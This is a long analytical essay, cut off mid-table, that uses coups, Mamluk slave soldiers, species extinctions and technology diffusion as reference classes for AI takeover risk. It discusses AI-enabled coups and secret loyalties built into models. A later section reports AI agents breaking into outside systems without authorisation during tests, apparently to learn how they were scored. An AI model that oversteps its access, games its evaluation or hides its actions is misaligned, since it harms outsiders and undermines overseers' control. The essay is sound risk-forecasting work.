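Conquest provides no yearly rate for AI takeover, because a people's chance of being conquered depended on who could reach them. Suppose an Aztec forecaster in 1518 had applied Laplace's rule to the 193 years since the traditional founding of Tenochtitlan, none of which had brought an invasion from overseas. The forecaster would have calculated a 1 in 195 chance, or about 0.5 percent, of such an invasion in the next year. That calculation would have left out how well Spaniards could build ships and how many of them had settled in Cuba. The forecaster would have done better to ask about the strange vessels that people on the coast had seen in 1517 and 1518.

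## Coups and slave soldiers who seized the state

Rulers can lose power to people they have armed, paid and trusted, as well as to strangers from overseas, as the Aztecs did. This is closer to the usual picture of an AI takeover, in which the systems that seize control already work for the people they displace. Political scientists have counted coups d'état carefully enough to give a yearly rate. Slave regiments overthrew their masters much less often, but they resemble AI more closely because their owners had trained them to be loyal.

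### Nearly five hundred attempts

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) defines a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by soldiers or other members of the state elite to unseat the chief executive. The attempt succeeds if they hold power for at least seven days, so the Soviet officials who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days in 1991 failed.

Powell and Thyne started from 14 earlier datasets and discarded about 800 entries. Some were only rumours or alleged plots, which governments sometimes invent to justify repression. Others were rebellions, protests or foreign invasions. They also left out 52 self-coups, in which a leader already in office takes powers that the law doesn't allow. They ended up with 457 coup attempts in 94 countries between 1950 and 2010, and 227 of them succeeded.

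By the end of 2023 the dataset had grown to 491 coup attempts, of which 245, almost exactly half, had succeeded. Vanguard's *Coup D'etat* (2025) reports that soldiers have since taken power in Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau, and Modern Ghana's *The Paradox Of Power* reports that they tried and failed in Benin. In August 2026 Powell and Thyne provisionally added an attempt in Niger and said that substantial revisions would follow.

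A broader definition changes the totals a lot. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 1,000 events between 1945 and 2023: 443 successful coups, 352 failed attempts and 205 conspiracies. The success rate is 56 percent without the conspiracies and 44 percent with them.

Officers whose coups fail may face prison or execution, so most presumably act only when they expect to win. Those who thought their chances were poor and didn't try are missing from the data. An AI system with less to lose might try at much worse odds, so the data don't establish that it would have an even chance of seizing a state.

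### From a count to a yearly hazard

A country-year is one country observed for one year, and there were about 12,000 of them between 1950 and 2023. Dividing 491 attempts by 12,000 gives 0.041 attempts per country-year, and dividing 245 successes gives 0.020. If coups happen independently at a constant rate λ, then

chance of at least one coup in t years = 1 − e^(−λt).

For successful coups this comes to 2 percent in one year, 18 percent in ten and 64 percent in fifty.

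The same formula works for a group of countries. A participant in the RAND Forecasting Initiative counted an average of 1.65 successful coups a year since 1960 in Powell and Thyne's data, apparently in Africa alone. At that rate, the chance of at least one successful coup is 81 percent in a year and 56 percent in six months.

Individual countries differ greatly from the average. Bolivia had 23 coup attempts between 1950 and 1984, while Mexico had none. The table shows the rate for different classes of countries.

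| Class | Attempts per country-year | Successes per country-year | Chance of a success within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All countries, 1950–2023 | 4.1% | 2.0% | 18% |
| All countries, 2011–2023 | 1.3% | 0.7% | 7% |
| Europe, 1950–2010 | 0.6% | 0.2% | 2% |
| Rich, established democracies since 1950 | not counted | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| Military regimes, 1950–2023 | 16% | 8% | 55% |
| Six African countries after a coup, 2020–2025 | not counted | 9% | 59% |

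Coup attempts worldwide fell from between five and ten a year to between two and four after 2001, according to Good Authority's *Where are coups most likely to occur in 2017*. The second row of the table is the 2023 totals minus the 2010 totals, so it doesn't account for any corrections to older entries.

The figure for rich democracies is the least certain, because no coup since 1950 has clearly succeeded in a country that was already rich and an established democracy. Such countries have had roughly 2,000 country-years, so Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 2,002 chance of a successful coup in the next country-year. The closest case is France in 1958, when an army revolt in Algeria brought down the government and parliament then legally voted Charles de Gaulle into office. Counting that as a successful coup would double the estimate.

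LSE's *Can we predict which countries are most at risk of a coup* similarly reports that over 90 percent of coups occurred outside democracies. But its non-democracies include hybrid regimes, which hold elections without being fully democratic. Coup risk also varies with a population's age, not only with wealth and democracy. Cincotta (2023), in *Population Age Structure and the Vulnerability of States to Coups d’État*, finds that countries with a median age of 25.5 or less are disproportionately vulnerable.

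Coups tend to lead to more coups, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026), and the last row of the table gives a rough idea of how much a recent coup raises the risk of another. Soldiers seized power in Mali, Guinea, Sudan, Burkina Faso, Niger and Gabon between August 2020 and August 2023. By the end of 2025, about 23 country-years had passed since these countries' first coups of the period, and Mali and Burkina Faso had each had a second successful coup. Each came within about nine months of that country's first. Two events are a very small sample, but the hazard is clearly not constant, and the formula underestimates the risk just after a coup and overestimates it in countries that have not had one recently.

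The highest success rate in the table is nearly two hundred times the lowest. The rates also apply only where an army able to overthrow the government already exists. Until AI systems have comparable access to weapons, communications or public office, none of these rates can serve as a yearly probability of AI takeover. Once they do, a forecaster who used the rates would still be assuming that AI systems are about as disloyal as army officers.

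### The regiment on the Nile

In the early ninth century the Abbasid caliphs, who ruled from Iraq, began building regiments of enslaved Turkic soldiers because they didn't trust their existing troops. Slave traders bought boys on the steppe, outside Muslim territory, since Islamic law forbids enslaving free Muslims. The boys converted to Islam and spent years learning to ride and fight, and their owner usually freed them when they finished training. These soldiers were called mamluks, from the Arabic for "owned".

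The system's safeguards made it hard for any family to build up power over several generations. A mamluk's sons were born free and Muslim, so they couldn't normally join the corps, and his land grant went back to the state when he died. But these rules did nothing to stop a whole regiment from acting together.

Al-Salih Ayyub, who became sultan of Egypt in 1240, feared his relatives and bought about a thousand mamluks. He housed them on an island in the Nile, and they became known as the Bahriyya, after the Arabic word for the river. In 1249 Louis IX of France invaded Egypt. Al-Salih died that November, and his widow, Shajar al-Durr, hid his death while she and the senior officers ran the state. The Bahriyya played a large part in defeating the crusaders, and the Egyptians captured Louis in April 1250.

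Al-Salih's son Turanshah had meanwhile arrived to take the throne. He started giving offices to his own followers and threatened his father's commanders. On 2 May 1250 the Bahriyya killed him. The officers put Shajar al-Durr on the throne, then replaced her with a mamluk named Aybak and appointed a child of the old dynasty as joint sultan. Mamluks ruled Egypt until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517.

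The takeover took about ten years from the founding of the regiment. But Aybak had the leader of the Bahriyya murdered in 1254, and many of its members fled to Syria. One of them, Baybars, became sultan only in 1260. Historians often regard him as the real founder of the Mamluk state, and if we date the takeover to his accession, it took twenty years.

Slave soldiers seized the state from this dynasty in Egypt more than four hundred years after the institution began, but they turned on their rulers much sooner in Iraq. Turkic guards murdered the caliph al-Mutawakkil there in 861, less than fifty years after the caliphs began recruiting them on a large scale, and soldiers had installed and removed four more caliphs by 870.

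The Bahriyya regiment had served for ten years before its coup, by which time slave soldiers had been in use somewhere for four centuries. A forecaster could similarly count from the deployment of a particular AI system or from the start of AI research. The ten years seem the better guide to the delay as defined here, since the Bahriyya could threaten the sultan only once they had been trained. But that figure comes from a regiment that succeeded, and it includes the time needed to train teenagers.

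### Trained to be loyal, but to whom?

Some people who write about AI see the Mamluks as a close precedent. A state created a class of servants and trained them to obey. The servants took on more of its essential work, then seized power during a succession crisis when the new ruler threatened to remove them. Afterwards they controlled their own recruitment, because mamluks bought and trained the new mamluks. On this reading, loyalty at the start doesn't guarantee loyalty later, and a takeover doesn't require superhuman intelligence. The servants only have to be better at their work than anyone else and able to act together.

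The historian David Ayalon described a mamluk's loyalty as personal, owed to the master who had bought, trained and freed him and to the comrades who had served the same master. The Bahriyya's training may therefore have worked as intended, since they fought for al-Salih until he died but had no such bond with his son. If so, the problem was less that their loyalty wore off than that it did not extend to al-Salih's successor. An AI company could face the same problem after a change of leadership.

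Admirers of the Mamluks note that they stopped the Mongols in 1260 and made Cairo one of the great cities of the medieval world. Critics of the analogy reply that the Mamluks needed people to grow their food and pay their taxes, while AI systems that could do all the work themselves would need some other reason to care about humans. One critic also expects rich and powerful people to use AI to make the world worse for a long time before a takeover by AI itself becomes plausible.

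The Mamluks attract attention because they won. Like the successful conquests, their case can show how long a takeover took, but not how often slave soldiers take over. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, a catalogue of historical parallels for thirteen dangers from superintelligent AI, has a similar bias towards disasters, and its author agreed in the discussion that some successful defences would have made it stronger. The Ottomans' defence against the Janissaries was partly successful. The Janissaries began in the fourteenth century as a corps of enslaved soldiers, and deposed and killed Sultan Osman II in 1622. But they never replaced the Ottoman dynasty, and Sultan Mahmud II destroyed the corps in 1826.

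### People who use AI to seize power

Coup statistics apply more directly to people who use AI than to AI systems acting for themselves. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could use AI to take over a country. Forethought, the research organisation that published the report, says in its summary (also titled *AI-enabled coups*) that the most likely perpetrators are heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI companies.

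AI that replaced the soldiers, officials and workers a dictator now depends on might be loyal to only one person. Developers might also build in secret loyalties, so that a system appeared to serve the public until it acted on them. A company executive could have one generation of AI systems insert such a loyalty into the next without any other human knowing. A few people might also keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them for planning, weapons design or hacking.

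An AI-enabled coup wouldn't require control of a whole army. Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

*Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* (Wiblin, 2025) discusses three routes: plotters could subvert the existing armed forces, a private group could build its own AI-controlled force, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle checks and balances. Powell and Thyne's data cover only the first, because a company with a private robot army is outside the state apparatus and an elected leader who removes the limits on his own power is carrying out a self-coup. The base rate for all three kinds of power grab combined must therefore be higher than the rate for coups.

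The low coup rate in rich democracies may also be a poor guide to their future. If coups fail there mainly because soldiers and civil servants would refuse to take part, replacing those people with obedient machines would remove the main reason the rate is low. Davidson and colleagues think AI-enabled coups could happen even in established democracies, and recommend that no single person be able to direct enough military AI to stage one.

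A successful AI-enabled coup could make an AI takeover more or less likely, though it wouldn't itself be one. In the forum discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argued that a person attempting a coup would have to trust AI with the means of seizing power, and couldn't easily use other humans to supervise it. Misaligned systems could then take power for themselves. If the systems instead handed power to the person who ordered the coup, that would be some evidence that alignment was working. Another participant expected much less risk of AI takeover after a successful coup, partly because it would end the race between developers within that country.

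### Chile, and the rest of the world

On 11 September 1973 the Chilean armed forces overthrew President Salvador Allende in a day, six months after his coalition won 44 percent of the vote in congressional elections. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses the coup as an analogue for a sudden loss of control to AI, because a powerful group inside the system coordinated secretly, then acted too fast for anyone to stop it. Chin acknowledges that all the conspirators were human, but thinks an autonomous AI system could one day organise something similar remotely.

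The 1973 coup in Chile fits less well as an example of a takeover without warning. Rebel tanks had attacked the presidential palace that June, and loyal troops had defeated them within hours. Many Chileans expected another attempt. On 23 August, Allende appointed Augusto Pinochet to command the army, wrongly believing him loyal, and Pinochet helped overthrow him nineteen days later.

A coup counts as successful in the data if its leaders hold power for seven days, whereas an AI takeover would have to last. Pinochet's dictatorship lasted almost seventeen years, but Chileans voted against extending his rule in 1988 and he left the presidency in 1990. Many successful coups are undone much sooner or were never meant to last. For example, the officers who took over Mauritania in 2005 held elections and barred soldiers from running. The Council on Foreign Relations advises that reversing a coup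 usually requires quick action and depends on how much support and control the ousted leader still has.

Coup makers have also always needed other people to obey them. An AI system might have to find human allies or rule through a human figurehead, as the Mamluks did with a child sultan. The system would need fewer human allies if machines did the work of soldiers and officials.

No coup has taken more than a small part of the world. If each country had an independent 2 percent chance of a successful coup in a given year, the chance that ten particular countries would all fall in the same year would be about one in a hundred million billion. Independence is a reasonable approximation for human armies, which have different officers and grievances, but not for armies that use copies of the same AI system. A hidden loyalty in those copies could make all ten armies turn on their governments at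 once. Forethought warns that a few compromised systems could give rise to an entire AI workforce.

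## New species, organisations and inventions

Every conquest and coup has moved power from some people to others. In his 2023 collection, Freitas-Groff looked beyond these to what happened to other animals when humans arrived, what became of inventions that might once have looked deadly, and how often manufacturers recall cars.

He estimates the chance that superhuman AI drives humans extinct and the share of humanity's resources that AI ends up controlling, which he calls "takeover". In an online discussion of the collection, he explained that people would keep their autonomy if they decided what AI systems did with those resources. He roughly guessed that AI would erode human autonomy over about 10 percent of the future, which is the closest he comes to a figure for disempowerment.

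The table gives his results for the first fifty years after superhuman AI arrives. Each result is an average of several estimates, which he weighted by judgment. The range of the estimates is in brackets.

| Reference class | Chance of human extinction | Share of resources AI controls |
|---|---|---|
| Newly capable species | 6.7% (0 to 67%) | 6% (almost 0 to 50%) |
| Known extinction risks | 0.005% (0 to 0.06%) | not estimated |
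| Governments and corporations | not estimated | 20% (5 to 50%) |
| Past inventions | 3.9% (0.6 to 6.3%) | 14% (1 to 18%) |
| AI systems to date | 0.07% (0 to 0.5%) | 31% (34 to 69%) |
| Product defects | 2.3% (almost 0 to 59%) | not estimated |

### Eight apes or 450 primates

Freitas-Groff gives most weight to the arrival of a species much more intelligent than those before it. This comparison is common. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for instance, points out that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves, and argues that our fate could come to depend on machines.

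*Megafauna biomass tradeoff as a driver of Quaternary and future extinctions* (Barnosky, 2008) reports that half of the mammal species weighing more than 44 kilograms died out between about 50,000 and 3,000 years ago, as did two-thirds of the genera (groups of closely related species). If humans caused these losses and are the only example of a much more intelligent newcomer, such a newcomer wipes out 50 percent of the large species around it.

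Freitas-Groff thinks other apes may belong in the class too, since they also have sizeable frontal lobes and use tools. There are eight living species of great ape, including humans, and as far as he knows the other seven have never driven anything extinct. The average is therefore

(50% + 7 × 0%) ÷ 8 = 6.25%.

If all of the roughly 450 primate species belong in the class, the average is 50% ÷ 450, or 0.11%. For genera, the divisor is four if the class is great apes, or 72 if it is all primates.

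| What humans destroyed | Humans alone | Average great ape | Average primate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large mammal species | 50% | 6.25% | 0.11% |
| Large mammal genera | 67% | 17% | 0.9% |
| All mammal species, projected over the next century | 16% | 2% | 0.04% |

Along the top row the result falls by a factor of 450, and all that changes is which animals count as examples.

There is a case for the larger divisors, because greater intelligence alone is evidently not enough for one species to control another. Freitas-Groff cites the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who observes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. However, a superhuman AGI would by definition have the abilities that chimpanzees lack, such as planning years ahead and inventing new technology. Gorillas and lemurs are therefore poor examples of what it might do, and the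 right divisor is one.

Freitas-Groff is inclined to think his species figures are too low, because absolute intelligence should matter as well as relative intelligence. But he says they may be too high because people get to design AGI, whereas mammoths had no influence over how humans evolved. Our control over the design is a good reason to expect less than 50 percent, but the number of monkey species doesn't measure how much less.

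The 6.25 percent is also an average of uneven outcomes. One ape species wiped out half of large species, and the other seven wiped out none. To turn the average into a probability of human extinction, a forecaster has to treat humanity as a species picked at random from those that met the newcomer.

Large species were much more likely to die out than small ones. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024) counts 57 species of land mammal weighing a tonne or more, of which 11 survived. Very few species weighing between one and nine kilograms died out. Large animals breed slowly, so hunters can easily kill them faster than they reproduce. Freitas-Groff could have started from a loss of 81 percent or from almost none, depending on the size of animal.

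His starting figures for the share of resources differ even more. Humans use about half of the world's land. Humans and their domesticated animals make up 4 percent of animal biomass but only 0.016 percent of all biomass. He then divides each figure by the same numbers of apes and primates.

He also includes mammals that people introduced to islands, because they had abilities the local wildlife had never faced. Each additional predator raised a given bird species' chance of dying out by about 0.6 percentage points, while plant-eaters didn't raise it.

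### What killed the mammoths

Researchers still disagree about how far humans caused the losses. Svenning and colleagues argue that humans were the main cause and that climate played little part. Earlier ice ages were just as severe, and large animals survived them. The extinctions also happened at different times in different places, mostly 60,000 to 40,000 years ago in Australia and New Guinea but only from about 20,000 years ago in the Americas. In places where no earlier kind of human had lived, the well-dated extinctions happened around or after the arrival of *Homo sapiens*.

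*Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* (Bergman, Pedersen and colleagues, 2023) adds genetic evidence from 139 large species that survived. Over 90 percent of them declined severely, and the declines match the spread of humans better than they match changes in climate. Several researchers worked on both papers, so the two are not fully independent.

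Other papers are less sure that humans caused the extinctions. *Destructive by nature* notes that of two recent modelling studies, one blamed the climate and the other humans. *Smilodon sabertooth bite marks, new perspectives on prey-predator models* calls the evidence for South America inconclusive. In Australia, archaeologists have yet to find a site where people killed any of the extinct animals. *Australia’s First Peoples* argues that people cut a well-known kangaroo bone only after it had dried out or fossilised, so the cut isn't evidence of butchery. According to *Collagen fingerprinting and sequence analysis provides a molecular phylogeny*, a few well-dated fossils could shift the Australian debate in either direction.

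The dispute over how many of the losses humans caused affects the forecast much less than the choice of divisor. If humans caused only half of the losses, the figures for large mammals halve. Dividing by 450 primates instead of eight apes makes the figure for species 56 times smaller.

Svenning and colleagues report emerging evidence that relatives of *Homo sapiens* were already driving large animals extinct in Africa and Eurasia, possibly more than two million years ago. Freitas-Groff counts only living species, so he leaves these relatives out. If he included them, he could no longer assume that every ape except *Homo sapiens* scores zero.

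He also compares the sudden arrival of humans in the Americas and Australia to a fast takeoff. In those regions, 62 to 80 percent of large species died out, compared with 11 to 26 percent in Africa and Eurasia, where animals had lived alongside earlier humans. But even the extinctions in the Americas and Australia were slow by human standards. Svenning and colleagues reject the "blitzkrieg" theory that hunters swept through whole continents, and the South American sites where people killed large animals span about 10,000 years.

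### The other humans

A reader asked Freitas-Groff whether competition between *Homo sapiens* and other human species was a closer comparison, since AI may also compete with people for the same resources, more than humans ever competed with elephants. He replied that he had looked into this and thought that perhaps one of about 18 species in the human genus, the Neanderthals, had died out because of *Homo sapiens*. That is about 6 percent, close to his other species figures. He found the evidence too unclear to include as a separate estimate, but it persuaded him to give the species class more weight.

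The denominator of 18 is too large. Most of those species disappeared before *Homo sapiens* spread out of Africa, so they can't count as having survived an encounter with it. Fossils and DNA suggest that only three or four others were still alive: the Neanderthals in western Eurasia, the Denisovans further east, and one or two small-bodied species on the islands of south-east Asia. All of them were extinct by about 30,000 years ago. The frequency is one in three or four if *Homo sapiens* was responsible only for the Neanderthals' extinction, and 100 percent if it was responsible for them all.

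Even the Neanderthal case is uncertain. In *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution*, Amadei, Lin and Fattorini (2025) sort the explanations into four groups, which could all be partly right: small and isolated populations, a changing environment, competition with *Homo sapiens*, and interbreeding. In their model, small groups of *Homo sapiens* repeatedly join Neanderthal communities and have children there. Neither species has any advantage, but the newcomers' genes replace almost all of the Neanderthals' genes within 10,000 to 30,000 years. Absorption alone could therefore explain the disappearance, though the model assumes an unlimited supply of newcomers. Freitas-Groff doesn't count absorption as extinction.

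The Neanderthals may already have been vulnerable when *Homo sapiens* spread through Europe about 45,000 years ago. In *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals*, Fotiadou, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) compared 59 sequences of Neanderthal mitochondrial DNA, which passes only from mother to child. Nearly all the late Neanderthals belonged to one branch, which began to diversify about 65,000 years ago after the population shrank, a decline that the climate probably influenced. They had therefore lost much of their genetic diversity before *Homo sapiens* spread through Europe.

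But climate alone doesn't explain the timing. *The Neanderthal niche space of Western Eurasia* finds that the area with a suitable climate was shrinking, but had been about as small twice before without the Neanderthals dying out. The presence of *Homo sapiens* may explain why they died out the third time. *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* reports that nobody has substantiated direct confrontations between the two species, and suggests that living in the same niche may have been enough to cause the extinction.

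A newcomer may therefore be able to replace a similar species without attacking it. But there were probably only a few thousand Neanderthals, compared with more than eight billion people today, and AI systems can't absorb humans by having children with them.

### Asteroids, governments and car recalls

Freitas-Groff also places AI in the class of things that people say could kill everyone. For this class he uses dangers that researchers have estimated with at least some data, such as asteroids, exploding stars and biological weapons. Bioterrorism has the highest estimate. Extrapolating from the death tolls of past attacks gives a 1 in 90,000 chance that a given attack would kill eight billion people, or 0.056 percent over fifty years at about one attack a year. The average for the whole class is about 1 in 19,000.

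He expects this to be too low for AI, because an asteroid doesn't pursue the survivors. The natural risks are also hard to estimate, because if such disasters had been common, there might be nobody here to estimate them. None of these dangers could take control of anything, so the class doesn't help with takeover.

For the share of resources, he looks at governments and corporations, which combine many minds and so might already count as superhuman. Government spending is 44 percent of American national income, corporations hold 54 to 63 percent of the world's assets, and 99.9 percent of people are citizens of a state. The average of all his figures is 40 percent, but the table gives half that because of how he converts biological time into computing time.

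These figures show that a share of resources is a poor measure of control. The American government spends a great deal, but voters can still remove the people who run it. Citizenship isn't a resource. Freitas-Groff recognises that organisations' resources are hard to separate from everybody else's because organisations consist of people, and that people may hand resources to organisations more willingly than to AI.

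He considers product defects much less informative. Of American car models, 58.5 percent were recalled within fifty years of production, and 8 percent had a recall that involved a risk of death. About a third of new drugs had a safety problem after approval, but only 1.35 percent were withdrawn because of one. These rates depend on what counts as a defect, and they rise when regulators become stricter. Recalls also work only if people can still take the product back, which they couldn't do after an AI takeover.

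### Inventions that might have looked deadly

To estimate the risk from a new technology, Freitas-Groff went through a list of historic inventions and picked those for which he could construct a story ending in something like extinction. None of them had caused it. With the Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, n harmless inventions give the next one a chance of

1 ÷ (2 + 2n).

From the same history, he gets 5 percent when he groups similar inventions into categories (which implies nine categories) and 0.6 percent when he counts each invention separately (which implies about eighty inventions).

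He also works out how high the risk could have been without making the record very surprising. With a 40 percent risk per category, people would have had a 1 percent chance of surviving all nine. So the record is strong evidence only against very high risks. The evidence may be weaker still, because nobody could have compiled the list if one of the inventions had killed everyone.

The formula has the same weakness as Laplace's rule when applied to takeover. Hardly any past invention could have taken control of anything, so n is close to zero and the formula gives roughly its starting value of one half.

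The record of social transformation is more informative, because some inventions did transform the world. Freitas-Groff estimates an 18 percent chance of change on the scale of writing or the industrial revolution for inventions that looked potentially transformative, and about 1 percent for historic inventions in general. Neither figure is a rate of takeover, because an invention can transform societies without taking control of them, as writing did.

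*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* rejects the use of reference classes to estimate the risk of extinction from AI. It dismisses animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes, and argues that even the collapse of the Soviet Union was far less unique than extinction caused by AI would be. This seems a fair criticism of the exact percentages, but the exercise still shows what a forecaster must believe to reach a high number. Only two of the figures that Freitas-Groff uses for extinction risk are above one half: the loss of large mammal genera, with no divisor, and the share of car models recalled, which he considers much less informative.

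### Counting incidents

Freitas-Groff studied AI systems to date using the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI. He first estimated how often a "critical" incident occurs, meaning one that kills or nearly kills many people, or that seriously disrupts a country or nearly does so. Since 1982, 1 in 9 major AI companies had had such an incident, compared with about 1 in 2,900 of all AI companies.

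He then estimated how likely an incident is to kill eight billion people, by fitting statistical curves to past death tolls. A bell curve gives a chance of practically zero. A Pareto distribution, which allows for rare but enormous events, gives up to 1 in 76,000. Multiplying this chance by the frequency of incidents gives the risk from, for example, one AI company.

A similar calculation for calendar years averages 0.0014 percent a year, or 0.07 percent over fifty years. The highest estimate, 0.01 percent a year, comes to about 0.5 percent. (His own summary gives 0.1 percent, which is the ten-year figure.)

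None of the curves passed a goodness-of-fit test. AI had killed people in at most a few dozen incidents, and perhaps fewer than ten. Freitas-Groff warns that such extrapolation deserves great scepticism. Whether the answer is zero depends mostly on which curve he uses.

His calculation is more useful for showing how risk grows with the number of systems. If each of n systems independently has a probability p of causing an incident, then

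chance of at least one incident = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

His estimate of extinction risk rises by a factor of 10 to 100 when he treats every company, patent or publication as a separate source of risk. A 1 in 2,900 chance per company becomes 99.3 percent across the roughly 14,400 companies that his figures imply. He concedes that the risks wouldn't really be independent.

He estimates AI's share of resources by extrapolating forecasts of automation, which reach 34 to 69 percent of the economy within fifty years. He reports an average of 31 percent, which is below that whole range, so he must have made a mistake. In any case, people can still direct work they have automated.

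### Agents acting without authorisation in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems without authorisation during tests of the agents' abilities. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that hundreds of agents had worked together in OpenAI's case. It thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

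These cases show that AI agents can overstep their authority in ways that harm outsiders, and that many can do so at once, so it isn't safe to assume that each system fails independently. But the cases don't provide a rate, because the public doesn't know how many times agents ran without incident, and nobody knows how many incidents went unnoticed. Tests of hacking ability also give an agent far more opportunity to break into something than most ordinary work does.

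Under Freitas-Groff's method, even a break-in by hundreds of agents could be partly reassuring. If such incidents counted as critical, they would raise the estimated frequency of critical incidents. But they caused no reported deaths, so they would also add zeros to the list of death tolls, which could lower the estimated chance that an incident kills everyone.

Forecasters extrapolate from small disasters to large ones. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* counts 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1 percent of the world's population within a decade, a rate of 2 percent a year. Events that killed 10 percent were about a tenth as frequent. If that pattern held for larger disasters, events that killed everyone would occur at a rate of 0.02 percent a year, or 1 percent over fifty years. This estimate is almost two hundred times Freitas-Groff's average for known extinction risks,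 and no event in history has been large enough to test it.

Extrapolating from small events to large ones works best when the same process produces both, as when an epidemic spreads from one town to the next. Unauthorised actions by AI stay small partly because people notice them and shut the systems down, whereas a takeover could happen only if people failed to do so. Even a thousand stopped incidents wouldn't show how often people would fail to stop a more capable system that expected them to intervene.

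The number of coup attempts is a better guide to successful coups than the number of AI incidents is to a takeover, because the plotters who failed were also trying to seize the state. As far as anyone knows, the AI agents of 2026 weren't trying to gain lasting control of anything. A later fall in incidents could mean either that developers had made their agents more obedient or that the agents had become better at hiding what they did.

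## The delay between capable AI and control

No one has seen AI take control of anything large, so forecasters often base their first estimate of how long a takeover would take on the time earlier technologies took to change the economy, usually several decades. Others think AI will speed up its own development and deployment so much that those earlier delays are a poor guide.

### Steam and electricity

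James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, estimates that steam added very little to British productivity before 1830. By then Britain had only about 160,000 horsepower of steam, roughly what it got from water, and steam engines made up about 1.5 percent of the country's capital. Even in 1870, mines and cotton mills used almost half of all steam power, and farms used hardly any. Crafts puts steam's main effect on productivity about eighty years after Watt's engine, and in the 2004 journal version puts the peak about a hundred years after it.

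Electricity took about half as long. New York and London had generating stations by 1881, but according to History News Network, there was little evidence in 1900 that electricity was making business more efficient. Factory owners had stacked their production lines on several floors around one huge steam engine, with belts that all ran at the same speed. Electric motors made a big difference only after owners redesigned the buildings and the flow of work. Crafts, citing the economic historian Paul David, dates the main gain in the United States to about forty years after the first commercial power stations. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), David compared computers to electricity to explain why productivity was growing slowly despite a wave of innovation in electronics.

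*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and newer technologies spread faster than older ones. This average measures the time until a technology reached a country, which could be long before it raised productivity there.

All these periods start with an invention or its first commercial use, whereas the delay before a takeover is measured from the point when AI can already take control. Much of steam's eighty years was spent improving the engine. Watt's design needed two and a half times as much coal as the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century. Those engines became economic for textile mills only after a better boiler was invented in the early 1840s, and steam had its greatest effect roughly ten to thirty years after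 that. A forecaster who adds eighty years to the date when capable AI arrives therefore counts the development time twice.

### How fast AI is spreading

By 2025, 40 percent of American employees said they used AI at work, up from 20 percent in 2023, according to the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025). The internet took about five years to spread as far as AI did in two. Anthropic says AI spread this quickly partly because it runs on equipment people already have and they can use it just by typing or speaking. *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (2026) fits S-shaped curves to the adoption of several technologies and finds the earliest and fastest growth for language models, though their adoption is still at an early stage.

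The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan reports in a slide presentation that 40 percent of American adults use generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. He estimates that this use raises labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI makes people about a quarter more productive while they use it.

Organisations often take longer than individuals to adopt AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that medical AI systems that diagnose as accurately as humans in research settings often need another three to five years for regulatory approval, clinical integration and training. It also reports that experts expect self-driving vehicles to remain limited in 2030. Small and medium-sized firms, which employ 60 percent of the world's workers, often lack the expertise and computing equipment to adopt AI.

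Rapid progress in AI can give a firm a reason to wait. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a firm that can commit to an AI system now or run a small trial first. Better AI raises the value of using it, but also the risk that a system the firm can't easily replace will soon be out of date. The gap between what AI can do and what firms use it for could therefore widen while AI improves quickly, even if managers act sensibly.

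None of these figures measures control. A survey would count an employee who drafts emails with AI and a general who lets it choose targets as one user each, even though the general gives up far more authority.

### From evolutionary time to computing time

Freitas-Groff faced a more extreme timing problem when he used the rise of humans as a guide to AI. He wanted to forecast the first ten and fifty years of superhuman AI, but humans took tens of thousands of years to gain their present share of the world's resources.

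He starts with the eventual outcome, in which a newly capable species ends up with 12 percent of the available resources, averaged over his measures. He then estimates how much of that share it would gain in the first ten or fifty years, using two ways of measuring time, weighted equally.

Under the biological clock, AI changes the world as slowly as a new species does. Humans captured almost nothing in their first fifty years, so he multiplies the eventual share by zero. He doubts the figure is exactly zero, but thinks one near zero deserves weight because even a superhuman AI might need considerable time to persuade or kill large numbers of people.

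The computational clock assumes that an intelligent being's effect depends on how much computation it has done. Freitas-Groff takes an estimate of the computation done by a human brain from Ajeya Cotra's *Biological Anchors* report, which forecasts advanced AI by comparing computers with brains. He combines this with the size of the human population to estimate how much computation humanity did between 1500 and 2022, when it captured most of its resources. Using Cotra's forecast of when superhuman AI will arrive and how much computing power it will have, he then calculates the chance that AI will match humanity's total. He gets 22.2 percent within ten years and 100 percent within fifty. The expected share of resources is therefore

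ten years: 12% × (½ × 0 + ½ × 22.2%) = 1.3%

fifty years: 12% × (½ × 0 + ½ × 100%) = 6%.

His own ten-year figure is slightly higher, at 1.5 percent. The next table shows how much the results depend on the weights. Its last two columns apply the same method to the 50 percent of large mammal species that died out after humans arrived, without dividing by the number of apes or primates. For those extinctions, which happened over a much earlier period, he puts the chance of matching humanity's computation within ten years at 24.7 percent.

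| Weight on the computational clock | Share of resources, ten years | Share of resources, fifty years | Species lost, ten years | Species lost, fifty years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
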